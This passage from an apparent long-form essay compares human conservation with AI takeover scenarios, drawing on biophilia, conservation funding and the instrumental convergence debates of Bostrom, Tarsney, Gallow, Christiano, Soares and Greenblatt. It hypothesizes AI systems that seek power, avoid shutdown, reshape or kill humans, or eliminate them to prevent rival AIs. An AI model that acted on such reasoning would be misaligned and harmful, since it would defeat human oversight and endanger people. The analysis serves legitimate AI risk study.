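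The most direct evidence that genes play a part comes from *People's desire to be in nature and how they experience it* (Chang, Cox and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 1,153 pairs of British twins. Identical twins have the same genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar surroundings, any extra likeness between identical twins must come from the other half of those genes. Doubling the difference between the two correlations therefore gives a rough estimate of heritability, the share of the differences between people that is due to genetic differences. For example, if the correlation were 0.50 for identical twins and 0.27 for fraternal twins, heritability would be 2 × (0.50 − 0.27) = 0.46.

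Chang and colleagues used a more elaborate model and estimated the heritability of "nature orientation", a person's comfort in nature and desire to be there, at 46%, with a 95% confidence interval from 26% to 67%. Heritability was 48% for how often people visited public green spaces, 34% for how often they used a garden, and 38% for how long they spent in it. Growing up in the same home made almost no difference, and experiences that twins didn't share explained more than half of the variation in each trait.

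This is weaker support for Wilson than it sounds. Heritability measures how much of the difference between people is due to genes, not whether everyone has a trait. Humans have two hands because of their genes, but the heritability of the number of hands is close to zero, since nearly everyone with fewer lost one in an accident or was born without one for non-inherited reasons. If biophilia were a universal instinct, it might also show little genetic variation. The participants were also 89% female and about 60 years old on average, and Gunnarsson and Hedblom note in *Biophilia revisited* that a heritability estimate is valid only for the population studied. Finally, people can enjoy the outdoors without wanting other species to survive, as was presumably true of many of the sportsmen who shot the last wild bison.

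Critics have long complained that biophilia is too vague to test. Kellert (1993), in *The Biophilia Hypothesis*, counted even hostile reactions to nature, or "biophobia", as part of it. If stroking a snake and running away from it both confirm the hypothesis, it is hard to see what could refute it. Kahn (1997), in *Developmental Psychology and the Biophilia Hypothesis*, raised the same concern, and Joye and De Block argued in *Nature and I are two* that the idea has conflicting interpretations and that other hypotheses can often explain the evidence for it. Gunnarsson and Hedblom defend an updated version in which the response varies. They cite an experiment in which 65% of 485 young Japanese men showed a stronger bodily sign of calm when walking in a forest than in a city, but the 35% who did not are a large share if the response is an instinct.

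Woods, Hare and colleagues (2026), in *Biophilia as a temperament trait, not a universal*, tried to make biophilia testable by treating it as a temperament, like sociability, that some people have more of than others. They showed pairs of pictures to 295 children at a zoo in North Carolina and a bonobo sanctuary near Kinshasa, in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The children chose, for example, between visiting a rainforest and visiting Paris. On average, they picked the wilder option half the time or less. Contrary to one prediction, children who feared animals more were no less attracted to wild places.

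Woods and colleagues conclude that strong biophilia isn't the norm in childhood, but their method made a middling average more likely. After a pilot study, they replaced some pairs of pictures, including those for which more than 75% of children had chosen the same picture. If nearly every child had preferred one forest picture to its paired city picture, that pair could have been removed. The failed prediction is more informative than the average, and at least suggests that this version of biophilia can be wrong.

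### Where the money goes

Donations and grants reveal more about people's priorities than clicks on photographs. Guenard, Hughes and colleagues (2025), in *Limited and biased global conservation funding means most threatened species remain unsupported*, analysed about 14,600 projects to conserve particular species between 1992 and 2016, which received nearly $2 billion in total. Down To Earth's *Wildlife conservation funds biased against smaller species* and Lee (2025), in *Who Gets the Lion’s Share?*, give the shares:

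| Group | Share of the money |
|---|---|
| Vertebrates | 82.9% |
| Invertebrates | 6.6% |
| Plants | 6.6% |
| Fungi and algae | Under 0.2% |
| Projects covering several of these groups | 3.7% |

Birds and mammals got 85% of the conservation funding for vertebrates, or about 70% of the total. Amphibians got less than 3%, though they make up about a quarter of threatened vertebrate species. The seven species of sea turtle got 87% of the money for reptiles, according to the University of Hong Kong's *Who Gets the Lion's Share?* (2025). Only about 6% of threatened species received any money, while 29% of the money went to species of Least Concern. Faunalytics' *You Win Some, You Lose Many* reports that grey wolves and brown bears, both Least Concern, had over 500 projects.

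The evolutionary hypothesis predicts the broad pattern, but it fits the details less well. Rodents are closer relatives of humans than elephants are, yet large mammals got 86% of the funding for mammals and rodents got very little. Birds and lizards are equally distant from us, since they descend from the same branch of the family tree, but funders greatly prefer birds. Elephants and rhinos also don't look much like babies. Size itself seems to matter, as it may have for the oak and the shark.

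Feelings may not be the only cause of the bias toward mammals. Alice Hughes, one of the researchers, says that collaborators have often switched to studying other animals because it was hard to get funding for their own. Neglected groups then have fewer specialists and more outdated assessments, which makes funding even harder to get. A mild preference for mammals could grow into a large bias this way.

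The figures also leave out most habitat protection, as Mongabay's founder, Rhett Ayers Butler, notes in *The bias in saving nature* (2025). The projects received about $80 million a year, roughly a thousandth of the $82.2 billion that governments spent on protecting biodiversity and landscapes in 2023. Habitat protection covers species whether or not people like them, such as the fungi in a national park's soil. *Past conservation efforts reveal which actions lead to positive outcomes for species* found that 58.7% of threatened species in the animal groups that IUCN has fully assessed had some conservation action in place, nearly ten times the share with funded projects in the other study.

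### Cases the feelings explain badly

Conservation extends beyond familiar animals with faces. Reef-building corals are more likely than other invertebrates to have some conservation action in place. Congress included plants in the Endangered Species Act, and the Act protected the snail darter, a small fish that hardly anyone had seen. Governments also protected Antarctica, which is mostly covered in ice.

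People may feel empathy for ecosystems too. *Nature can suffer, too*, a June 2026 study, found that people who reported more empathy with humans also reported more with natural ecosystems. But the link was at least as strong for urban ecosystems, so some participants may have given high ratings to everything.

There are also exceptions among animals. Ragusa (2025), in *Why Humans Prefer Phylogenetically Closer Species*, observes that octopuses and parrots get more sympathy than their evolutionary distance from us would predict, while bats, hyenas and rats get less. Ragusa, an obstetrician, thinks signs of intelligence and sociability often override relatedness. That may be right, but rats are clever and sociable, so reputation must also matter a lot.

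Cultural differences are another difficulty. The American children in the study by Woods and colleagues were more willing than the Congolese children to have wild animals near their homes and to visit wild places. One 11-year-old girl in Kinshasa preferred the city because the other place "might have a crocodile". Although the samples aren't quite comparable, since the American families had paid to visit a zoo and the Congolese children were on a free school trip, we wouldn't expect the gap from inborn feelings alone.

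Change over time is the hardest thing to explain with evolved feelings. Human genes have barely changed since the 1870s, when hide hunters were clearing the Great Plains of bison, so these feelings can't explain why Americans passed the Endangered Species Act a century later. The feelings can help explain which animals people thought of first when they began to worry about extinction.

### How a feeling becomes a rule

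Culture can extend the effects of a narrow feeling to species that don't evoke it. Suppose some people love otters and want their town to stop a factory from poisoning the river. To persuade neighbours who don't care about otters, they need a reason that others can share, as in Singer's account of moral argument. They might say that nobody should wipe out a species for profit. That reason also covers the river's mussels, and if the town turns it into a bylaw, an inspector has to protect them too. Children who grow up with the rule learn to think of people who break it as bad neighbours. Eventually someone may sincerely defend the mussels without ever having felt anything for them.

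Charles Darwin described the last part of this process in 1871, in a passage quoted in *The Complexity of the Human–Animal Bond*. He calls sympathy for animals one of the latest moral acquisitions and says that, once a few people practise it, "it spreads through instruction and example to the young". The campaign to save whales probably owed much of its success to this kind of teaching, since few of its supporters had ever encountered a whale.

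Experiments with children offer some support. Bowie and colleagues (2021) tested 1,088 children in Congo, China and the United States and found no sign that they wanted to save forests for the forests' own sake. Even children at a conservation summer camp wouldn't donate tokens to save a forest unless the researchers rewarded them with candy or punished them for refusing. Yet the children in the 2026 experiment gave more after adults encouraged them to empathise with nature. Children seem capable of concern that others can direct toward a forest, but they don't reliably direct it there themselves.

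Legal protection usually covers more species than conservation funding does. A law may protect a mussel and a bear in the same words, but the bear will probably get more money. Conserving popular animals doesn't reliably protect other species either. The zoologist José Prenda, in Science Media Centre Spain's *Conservation efforts focus on a few popular species* (2025), says that popular animals are poor indicators of where other species are abundant, so helping them may do little for more threatened ones.

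### Would a different mind need the same feelings?

None of these feelings seems necessary for every act of restraint. People protect corals without finding them cute, and an islander on Niue can leave a sacred place alone out of reverence, without empathising with anything that lives there. Most people need only obey the rules, as TVA's directors did, but somebody has to want those rules for a reason other than gain. In humans, tenderness and empathy may well have been necessary to get conservation started. We can't tell from the human record whether they were, because every society that has protected anything consisted of people who had those feelings.

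In *Self-perceived empathic abilities of people with autism towards living beings*, autistic participants also reported more empathy with species closer to humans, though the increase was weaker for our nearest relatives. So people who process social signals somewhat differently can still have a similar pattern of concern. This is only a small hint about other kinds of minds, because autistic people share nearly all of their evolutionary history with everyone else.

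An intelligent species descended from sea turtles, which bury their eggs and leave, would have no reason to find big eyes and round cheeks touching. It might still value the variety of life, as some people value old languages they can't speak, or it might learn a rule against extinction from others. Both are possible, but the evidence about humans doesn't show that either is likely. Whether training could give an AI a similar concern is a separate dispute.

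Copying human feelings exactly into a machine might not help us much. Participants in Miralles and colleagues' experiment felt the most empathy for species that resembled them. A machine with that kind of empathy might feel the most for other machines and very little for humans.

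## Does human conservation count against instrumental convergence?

Bostrom's worry about powerful AI depends on instrumental convergence. Human conservation looks like an exception to that thesis, because people could use the land in their national parks but mostly don't.

Whether human conservation is an exception to instrumental convergence depends on what the thesis claims. Bostrom starts from the idea that certain means would help with a wide range of goals, and infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those means. Gallow objects in *Instrumental Divergence* that this doesn't follow. Being a billionaire might help Gallow in many ways, but Gallow isn't likely to try to become one, because it would take too much time and might not work. Thorstad (2026) adds in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that wanting some power doesn't imply wanting so much that everyone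 else loses theirs. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law.

It therefore helps to separate three claims:

- **Usefulness:** power and resources help with most goals.
- **Pursuit:** capable agents will therefore seek them by default.
- **Harm:** weaker beings will fare badly as a result.

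### Conservationists need power too

Conservation is no evidence against the usefulness claim, because conservationists also need power and resources to get what they want. Owning a forest would help a conservationist protect it, just as it would help a logger cut it down. Hawke could block the Antarctic minerals convention because Australia was one of the seven countries that had to agree to it, and Yellowstone had to buy bison to rebuild its herd.

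Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, treats power as the range of outcomes an agent can bring about, or more exactly the range of probabilities it can give them. Suppose the owner of a forest can log it or leave it standing, while a tenant can only leave it standing. An agent that wants timber would rather be the owner, and an agent that wants the trees to stay loses nothing by owning the forest. If ownership is free and we know nothing about an agent's goals, we should therefore expect it to choose ownership more often than tenancy. Nature reserves don't contradict this result, however many there are, because an owner who turns a forest into a reserve is using the power to decide what happens to it.

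### Will capable agents seek power by default?

Real choices are seldom so simple, because gaining one kind of power often means giving up another. Suppose a valley could become a farm, a forest, a town or a reservoir. A resident can join the planning board and rule out one of these, which leaves the other three equally likely. Or the resident can run a campaign that raises the chance of one outcome to a half and leaves the others at one in six each.

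A resident who objects only to the reservoir should join the board, since a campaign would leave a one-in-six chance of a reservoir. A resident who wants only the forest should campaign, because that gives a one-in-two chance of getting it instead of one in three. We can't tell which option gives a resident more useful power without knowing something about what the resident wants. Tarsney uses a choice with this structure to prove that no measure of power can both rank every pair of options and predict how agents with unknown goals will choose between them.

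The prediction that agents will seek power is stronger for an agent that could gain near-absolute power, because being able to bring about almost any outcome helps with almost any goal. It is weaker in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people can't expect to gain that much power and seeking it is risky. Humans together have something close to absolute power over gorillas, but no person or government has ever had it over the rest of humanity. The behaviour of people and governments is therefore weak evidence about an agent that could gain such power.

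Gallow, who is more sceptical, imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires we draw at random from all possible desires. Between any two options with different consequences, Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other, even if one involves seizing resources. When there are more options, or a series of choices, Sia does tend to leave less to chance, keep the same desires, and choose paths that offer more choices later.

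For example, Sia can take today's prize or wait for one of four others on later days. If each of the five is equally likely to be Sia's favourite, Sia will wait 80% of the time. But this bias toward more choices can favour risking death. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, after surviving, choose again. Sia is more likely to play. The same bias might even slightly favour conservation, because extinction is irreversible and so exterminating a species closes off some later choices.

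Gallow concludes that instrumental convergence contains "some grains of truth" but is mostly false. Gallow and Tarsney disagree partly because they make different assumptions about what agents can care about. Gallow's agent, Sia, can care about anything that distinguishes two options, including the act itself, and might dislike interrupting a calculation of pi to seize other people's atoms, while Tarsney's agents care only about final outcomes. Gallow's assumption fits humans better, since many people who oppose whaling object to the killing itself. But developers don't draw an AI's goals at random, so neither result settles what real systems will do. Tarsney notes that a 50% chance of a power-seeking superintelligence "would be more than enough to worry about".

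Counting possible goals can be misleading in another way. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, in a certain sense, most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes favour avoiding shutdown, because shutdown leads to one outcome and staying on leads to many. Thorstad replaces shutdown with "Dreamland", which the agent can never leave but where it can do a huge number of harmless things, such as counting sheep. By the same counting, most agents should go to Dreamland and stay there. If that seems unlikely, it is because we can infer little about what a particular agent wants from the number of outcomes. People leave some forests alone, even though there are many ways to use a forest and only one way to leave it alone. Sharadin adds in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that such arguments first need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal.

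Human history fits quite well with a modest version of the pursuit claim, in which agents seek resources by default. Since 1850, people and their domesticated mammals have grown from about half the total weight of all mammals to about 95%. Conservation counts only against a stronger version, in which capable agents take everything they can.

### Four readings of conservation

An agent can gain a lot of power without hurting anyone. Tarsney imagines friends ordering pizza who all like the same toppings and are so deferential that any of them could change the order by asking. Each has absolute power over the order, and none of them is worse off. But when agents want different things and won't defer, one agent's power at least partly reduces another's. For instance, the villagers' livestock competed with the last aurochs for grass.

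When a stronger side conflicts with a weaker one, the weaker side's fate depends on why the stronger side holds back. Bostrom lists reasons why a dominant agent might leave a technology undeveloped. The technology may be of no use to the agent, require too many resources, or threaten the agent's own stability. Developing it may also violate one of the agent's final values or a commitment the agent has made not to develop it. People leave animals alone for similar reasons, which suggest four ways to interpret conservation.

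| Why people protect a species | If protection gets more expensive | If the species becomes useless to people |
|---|---|---|
| They want it to exist (a final value) | They protect less, but will still pay something | They carry on |
| They want to use it later (prudent management) | They stop once it costs more than it will bring in | They stop |
| They have little to gain by taking it (low opportunity cost) | They stop | They leave it alone until they want its habitat |
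| Somebody makes them (outside constraint) | They try harder to change the rules | They obey as long as the enforcers still care |

When protecting a species requires little sacrifice and the species is useful, all four readings predict the same behaviour, so we can't use most conservation to determine which is right. Whales are more informative because they became useless to most countries. If the prudent management reading were right, those countries would have lost interest in whales, but they voted to protect them. Low opportunity cost explains why they stopped hunting, but not why they made an effort to stop others.

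The remaining explanations predict different behavior as conservation becomes more expensive. Most of the recorded cuts to protected areas were connected with mines, dams and other industrial projects, as we would expect if people protected the land because the opportunity cost was low. The oil industry's exemption in the Gulf of Mexico looks more like a constraint that failed. But Ecuadorians voted to leave the Yasuní oil in the ground when it was already earning money, which is hard to explain unless many of them cared about the forest or its people for their own sake. All four motives probably play a part, and caring about nature for its own sake seems to be a real motive but weaker than the others.

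For weaker beings with nothing to offer, restraint gives much reassurance only if it comes from a final value. People who manage trout prudently or stay out of worthless mountains are doing what instrumental convergence would lead us to expect. An outside constraint wouldn't hold back an agent with no rivals, though Bostrom allows that agents competing with others of similar power may not find it worthwhile to expand.

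### How much would an agent leave to others?

A final value can be too weak to protect anyone, and how weak is too weak depends on how the agent trades it off against everything else it wants. Suppose an agent has R units of resources. It spends x on itself and leaves y to others, so x + y = R, and it chooses the split that maximises

(1 − w) ln x + w ln y

Here w is the weight it gives to others, between 0 and 1, and ln is the natural logarithm. The logarithm builds in diminishing returns, since going from 1 unit to 2 adds as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. At the best split, the last unit is worth the same on either side:

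(1 − w)/x = w/y

Substituting x = R − y gives y = wR. The agent leaves others the same share, w, however rich it becomes. If w is 0.001, it leaves them 1 unit when it has 1,000 and 1,000 units when it has a million.

Another agent maximises x + vy, where x is what it keeps and y is what it leaves to others. Giving away a unit lowers x by 1 and adds only v to the total, so if v is below 1 the agent gives nothing. The shape of an agent's preferences can therefore matter more than how much it cares, since an agent that values others' resources at 99% of its own leaves them nothing, while an agent with a w of only 0.001 leaves them a thousandth of everything.

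Humans seem closer to the logarithmic agent. They spend about 0.08% of world output on protecting biodiversity and landscapes, as if w were 0.0008. A few poorer countries, such as Namibia, spend as large a share of their output as the most generous rich ones. The comparison is loose because humanity isn't one agent and much of the spending has other motives.

The logarithmic model is also too optimistic, because it guarantees others something whenever w is positive. As y approaches zero, ln y falls without limit, so the agent treats leaving others with nothing as infinitely bad. A real agent might consider their extinction only slightly bad, and could then leave them nothing.

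Even with a guaranteed share, the others can end up far worse off than before. Suppose they had all 1,000 units before the agent arrived and took control. With a w of 0.001 they keep 1 unit, and the agent has to become a thousand times richer before they have 1,000 again. Wild mammals have suffered this kind of loss and so far have recovered little of it.

### When survival has a fixed cost

Often an agent has to decide whether to spare others at all. A species needs a minimum amount of habitat, and half of that may be no better than none. Suppose this minimum costs 1 unit, and the agent gets a satisfaction of 0.001 from knowing that the others survive. Its own spending is still worth ln x. It will spare them if the unit they need is worth less to it than that satisfaction:

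ln R − ln(R − 1) < 0.001

| The agent's resources | What it loses by sparing them | What it gains | Does it spare them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.105 | 0.001 | No |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.001 | No |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | Yes |

The agent starts sparing the others once it has just over 1,000 units. It cares no more about them at 10,000 units than at 10, but at 10,000 another unit is worth so little to it that a tiny preference for sparing them is enough. For an agent without diminishing returns, another unit is always worth 1, so a satisfaction of 0.001 never outweighs it.

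This result depends on the cost of sparing others staying fixed while the agent gets richer. If the inventions that make the agent ten times richer also make the others' land ten times more valuable, sparing them costs the same share of its wealth as before. Inventions can also make remote reserves more valuable.

The result also depends on the agent caring at all. *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, predicts that a superintelligence probably wouldn't. They imagine an AI with anything from a hundred to ten million strange preferences, none of which it could best satisfy by keeping people happy and free. Some of these preferences would be open-ended, so more resources would always help satisfy them. They accept that an AI could in principle care deeply about humans, but they don't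 think this is likely by default.

Diminishing returns wouldn't keep an agent from expanding either. Bostrom points out that even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use the rest of the universe to defend it and to compute better ways of running it. Once the agent could build probes that copy themselves, this would take few resources. In the model, such growth helps weaker beings whom the agent values slightly, as long as the agent doesn't use up their planet before it gets any others.

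### Would greater intelligence bring better values?

The model takes the agent's concern for others as given. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, suggest that a highly intelligent agent might come to care about others by thinking about its goals. They argue that the usual case for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. To escape human control, an AI would need general intelligence, like a person's but greater. But the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end.

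Müller and Cannon use the example of a superhuman player of the board game Go. A program that only looks for good moves threatens nobody. It becomes dangerous if it can think about the world outside the game and realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that killing all humans would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why an AI capable of those thoughts couldn't also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go. People can do this, as when an adult lets a child win at chess.

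In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that considering a thought is different from coming to believe it. A superintelligent Go player could consider whether killing everyone is bad. But if "bad" means "leads to fewer wins", the answer may be no, and greater intelligence would only make the AI less likely to get the answer wrong. Similarly, an AI whose goal is to make paperclips might consider switching to the goal of preserving ecosystems. It would have to judge the switch by its current goal, and keeping that goal will usually lead to more paperclips.

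Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute part of this in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, the AI could give up its goal of making paperclips without being irrational, but it would still need some reason to start protecting ecosystems instead of, say, making thumbtacks.

Häggström accepts that intelligence might be enough to make an AI act morally if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels an agent to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims, and Häggström doubts that all of them are true but doesn't rule it out. That possibility lowers the risk from AI but doesn't remove it.

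The change in attitudes to whales looks like the sort of rethinking that Müller and Cannon have in mind. Häggström's less flattering explanation is that people change their goals so readily because they don't clearly know what their goals are. Either way, people who reconsidered whaling could already feel for animals, but an AI might lack such feelings.

Today's AI systems can at least recognise what people care about. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said it would not, because its aim would be to save lives without causing unnecessary harm. This is some evidence that such a model wouldn't interpret a goal as crudely as the imaginary paperclip maker does. But a sensible answer in a conversation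 is weak evidence of what a system would do if it had real power and something to gain.

An AI with excellent values might not spare humans either. Müller and Cannon mention, without endorsing them, some arguments that human extinction would be the best outcome ethically. In a passage that Häggström quotes, Bostrom considers the possibility that morality requires maximizing pleasure, which human brains produce very inefficiently. As a compromise, he suggests devoting almost the whole accessible universe to pleasure and keeping one galaxy, the Milky Way, for humans and other animals. That would leave about a hundred billion galaxies for pleasure, so an agent in the logarithmic model would be equally generous if its w were about one hundred-billionth.

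## Would an AI care about humans a little, as humans care about other species?

A very rich agent may spare weaker beings that it cares about only slightly, but it has to care about them at least a little. People who expect different outcomes from an AI takeover, in which misaligned AI systems gain effectively all power over human affairs, often disagree about whether the AI would care about humans even that much. Paul Christiano thinks it quite possibly would, and his main evidence is that humans care a little about other species.

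### A millionth and a trillionth

In 2023 Christiano argued online with Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, about whether an AI would show slight kindness. Slight kindness, which Soares calls "pseudokindness", is a willingness to spend a tiny share of one's resources on what weaker beings want. Christiano thought that humans collectively spend much more than a millionth of their resources this way. As he understood Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, they were about 90% sure that an AI would spend less than a trillionth. He found it strange to be so confident that the next very intelligent minds would be a million times less kind than humans, the only ones we have observed.

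In 2023, a millionth of world output was about $107 million, and a trillionth was about $107. Governments spent $82.2 billion that year on protecting biodiversity and landscapes. Much of that spending was meant to serve human interests, and preserving a species isn't the same as giving its members what they want. But if even one dollar in 700 went toward giving animals what they want, that would still be more than a millionth of world output.

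Another participant in the debate pointed out that humans also spend far more on things that animals would hate, such as slaughterhouses. An agent that cares slightly about the weak will help them only when doing so doesn't conflict with something it wants more. Christiano accepts this. He put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, and thought that allowing a takeover would probably be a mistake even if it didn't kill billions. He was arguing against people who were nearly certain that everyone would die.

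One objection is that humans ask whether an AI would be kind only because they happen to be kind themselves. Christiano replies that this would be a fair complaint about art, since humans liking art is a poor reason to expect an AI to like it. But he argues that any species about to build a powerful AI would want to know whether the AI would be kind, so humans would ask this even if they weren't kind.

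Yudkowsky thinks humans became kind through a series of accidents. For example, they needed to trade favours, and they used empathy to work out what other people were thinking. He expects an AI to have a different history and therefore almost no chance of ending up kind. Christiano draws the opposite conclusion from the same accidents. He argues that if many separate things each made humans a bit kinder, something in another mind's history may well have the same effect.

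They disagree partly about how the accidents combine. Suppose that five features can contribute to kindness, and that a new kind of mind has an independent 30% chance of having each. The chance of slight kindness is then 83% (1 − 0.7⁵) if any one feature is enough, but about 0.2% (0.3⁵) if all five are needed. We can't tell from the human record which case is closer to the truth, since it covers only one kind of mind.

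Christiano found one of the counterarguments compelling. Human feelings evolved mostly before people were clever enough to notice when kindness put them at a disadvantage. But developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter, so if kindness regularly lowers its score, training could remove it. He doubts this would usually happen, since developers reward models for treating people well.

### What would an AI do for people it cared about?

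Soares's main reply is that there are many ways an AI could care about what people want, and most of them would not leave people alive and well. For example, it might grant everyone's wishes, and then only the people who wished most carefully would survive. If it tried to satisfy a baby, it would have to decide whether the baby should grow up.

He also doubts that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He might spend $5 to satisfy the preferences of all the world's fish, but he would rather spend it on fish that eventually learned the meaning of friendship. An AI might similarly preserve something it regarded as humanity, improved to its own taste, and people alive today might find that about as bad as death.

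Christiano answered that ordinary people don't help like this. He said they try something else if a creature clearly hates their help, and they don't kill it if it asks them not to. Soares thought the danger was more gradual, because beings with inconsistent wishes can agree to each of a long series of changes and end up with a result they would never have chosen. But the exchange made him think it more likely that an AI would keep humans and alter them instead of killing them.

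People mostly try to keep wild species as they are, which supports Christiano's view. But they also bred wolves into pugs, which struggle to breathe because people like flat faces.

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss conservation in *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, another online supplement to their book. They call the wish to preserve nature a "weird contingent drive" and expect an AI to have strange desires of its own instead. They also think we shouldn't hope for an AI that cares about other species the way humans do, since people fight for pandas and let the giant earwig die out in obscurity. Research on conservation funding supports their point about this favoritism, though laws often protect less popular animals such as mussels too.

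Their better example is the screwworm fly, which lays its eggs in living animals so that the larvae eat their way out. People with good enough technology might redesign the fly to use plants instead. An AI might find some human state of mind just as repellent and produce a new breed of humans without loneliness, or without music. The example doesn't depend on neglect, since kinder and more capable humans would interfere with the fly more, and it would have no say. But a fly that lays its eggs in plants is still alive, so the example is a reason to doubt that an AI would leave humans alone, and hardly a reason to expect extinction.

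### Cows and horses

In a separate essay, Soares asks what would happen if an AI didn't care about people at all. A common reply is that people don't kill all the cows. Soares says this is partly because nobody can yet take a cow apart and make something more useful from the pieces. If laboratory-grown meat becomes good enough, the number of cows may collapse. The number of horses fell sharply after cars were invented, and the horses that are no longer economically useful are kept because some people enjoy having them.

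The cows are in the position of the young trout in the imaginary lake, while the remaining horses are closer to the char. Soares agrees that an AI wouldn't kill people if it felt about them as riders feel about horses, but he thinks nobody knows how to build such an AI.

Soares adds a reason for an AI to kill people that has no parallel in conservation. People who had built one superintelligence could build another, and the second might threaten the first. Gorillas can't build a rival to humanity, so humans don't run this risk by leaving them alone. An AI could presumably guard against a rival by taking away people's computers, but Soares thinks killing everyone would be easier than watching everyone.

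### Bees, jellyfish and plankton

A more hopeful argument is that species of very unequal power seldom fight until one is wiped out. Some cooperate, as people do with the bees that pollinate their crops. Others avoid each other, as swimmers avoid jellyfish without trying to exterminate them. Most often the stronger species ignores the weaker one, as people ignore plankton. On this view, a more capable AI wouldn't necessarily be more likely to exterminate people, because its capability would make them easier to avoid as well as easier to kill.

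This accurately describes most relations between species, but none of the examples involves restraint. People look after bees because they need them, and leave jellyfish alone because killing them isn't worth the trouble. Plankton are in the same position as the snails at the imaginary lake.

Keeping out of people's way also wouldn't be enough to avoid harming them. An expanding AI would have to give up resources they need to survive. Soares points out that it wouldn't need to choose between the energy in the Sun and the energy in the Earth's forests, because it could take both. If it completely surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, the Earth would freeze, even if the AI had never considered people.

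In *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, Van Belle (2026) suggests that a superintelligence might have another motive for treating humans well, the hope that its own, even more powerful successor would treat it the same way. Van Belle has high confidence in this principle and low confidence that morality rises with consciousness, but admits that none of the paper's principles has empirical support. Hoping for good treatment later is a form of prudence, and it has had little visible influence on humans, hardly any of whom protect gorillas to set an example for AI.

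### Greenblatt's estimates

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt expects about half of all people to die if misaligned AIs take over, and he puts the chance of human extinction in that case at about 25%. He calls the notes "pretty low-effort" and the topic very speculative.

He bases his case for survival on how few resources it would take. Keeping people alive would probably delay the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, which he thinks would reduce the resources it could eventually reach by well under a billionth. The Earth receives only about half a billionth of the Sun's light, so the AI would also lose little energy by leaving a gap in its solar collectors for that light.

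Greenblatt estimates about an 85% chance that an AI would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive. It might care about them, or it might expect other powerful beings, such as aliens, to reward it for sparing them. Human conservation is evidence only about the first motive. He thinks there is a 20% chance that a slight motive wouldn't be enough, so the chance that an AI has such a motive and that it is enough is 0.85 × 0.8, or about 70%. After adjusting for AIs that care a good deal or don't want to expand quickly, he estimates a 15% chance that industrial expansion kills everyone.

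He adds about 4% for an AI that actively wants people dead or changed beyond recognition, and about 4% for a takeover that itself kills everyone. That brings the sum to 23%, close to his overall figure of 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds 26 percentage points to the expected deaths and brings them to about half of all people.

An AI that cares slightly about humans might still fail to protect them. An impatient AI might see even a month's delay as a serious loss. Several AIs racing each other for resources might all feel unable to slow down to spare people, much as whaling captains felt unable to spare a whale. An AI might also never get round to protecting people. Greenblatt observes that human organisations are very bad at tiny tasks that need few resources and are unrelated to the rest of their work.

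An AI that cares slightly about people also might not give them a slight share of resources if it has no diminishing returns to resources. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes describes an AI that would spare people but share nothing more with them. Suppose it gains 1,000 points from each star it uses and loses 1 point for each living person it kills. Killing 8 billion people would lose it as many points as giving up 8 million stars, so it would leave the Sun alone. But if it gained only 10 points from giving people another star, it would use that star itself.

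The same commenter puts the chance that an AI would have any motive to spare people at no more than 10% to 15%. Replacing the 85% in Greenblatt's calculation with the midpoint of that range, 12.5%, lowers the chance that an AI has such a motive and that it works from about 70% to 10%. Most of Greenblatt's optimism therefore depends on his 85% estimate, which nobody can check by measurement.

The commenter argues that an AI would care about people in the right way only if its developers had largely succeeded, in which case it wouldn't have taken over. This seems right about strong concern for people but is less convincing about slight concern, because an AI could like people a little and want power much more. Many people are fond of gorillas, for example, but gorillas have still lost much of their forest.

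### Do language models pick up concern from human writing?

Today's models learn from human text, and developers then train them further to behave well. Christiano thinks this gives them at least as many chances to become kind as humans had. In *Claude's Constitution*, a statement of its intentions for its Claude models, Anthropic says it expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default because of that text. Soares replies that a model can predict what a caring person would write without caring about anything. Human writing also includes cruelty, so learning from all of it could produce almost any character.

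How AI models treat animals is a rough check on whether a powerful AI would care about weaker beings. Humans aren't the weaker party in most conversations with a chatbot, but animals are weaker than both. Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (*Speciesism in AI*, 2025) gave 17 models 1,003 statements that treat animals as existing for human use, such as praise for a pigskin jacket. On average, the models recognised 86% of the statements as speciesist but judged only 34% to be wrong. They condemned fur (49%) more often than meat (28%), much as people in Western countries do. More capable models weren't consistently more critical.

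Seven models also had to choose which of two sinking boats to save. They nearly always saved one human over as many as 100 dogs or pigs, a stronger preference for humans than people had shown. The models probably favored humans for their greater mental abilities, which is not a reassuring reason. When Jotautaitė and colleagues described a human and a chimpanzee as having equal mental abilities, none of the models preferred the human. When the chimpanzee was more able, five of the seven saved the chimpanzee.

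A superintelligence that ranked lives by mental ability would rank humans well below itself. The finding is tentative, because the questions drew attention to ability and the models' training data probably included descriptions of such surveys. But it suggests that a model can put humans first today because of their mental ability, a reason that would no longer apply once the model was smarter than humans.

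### Bullfights and tractors

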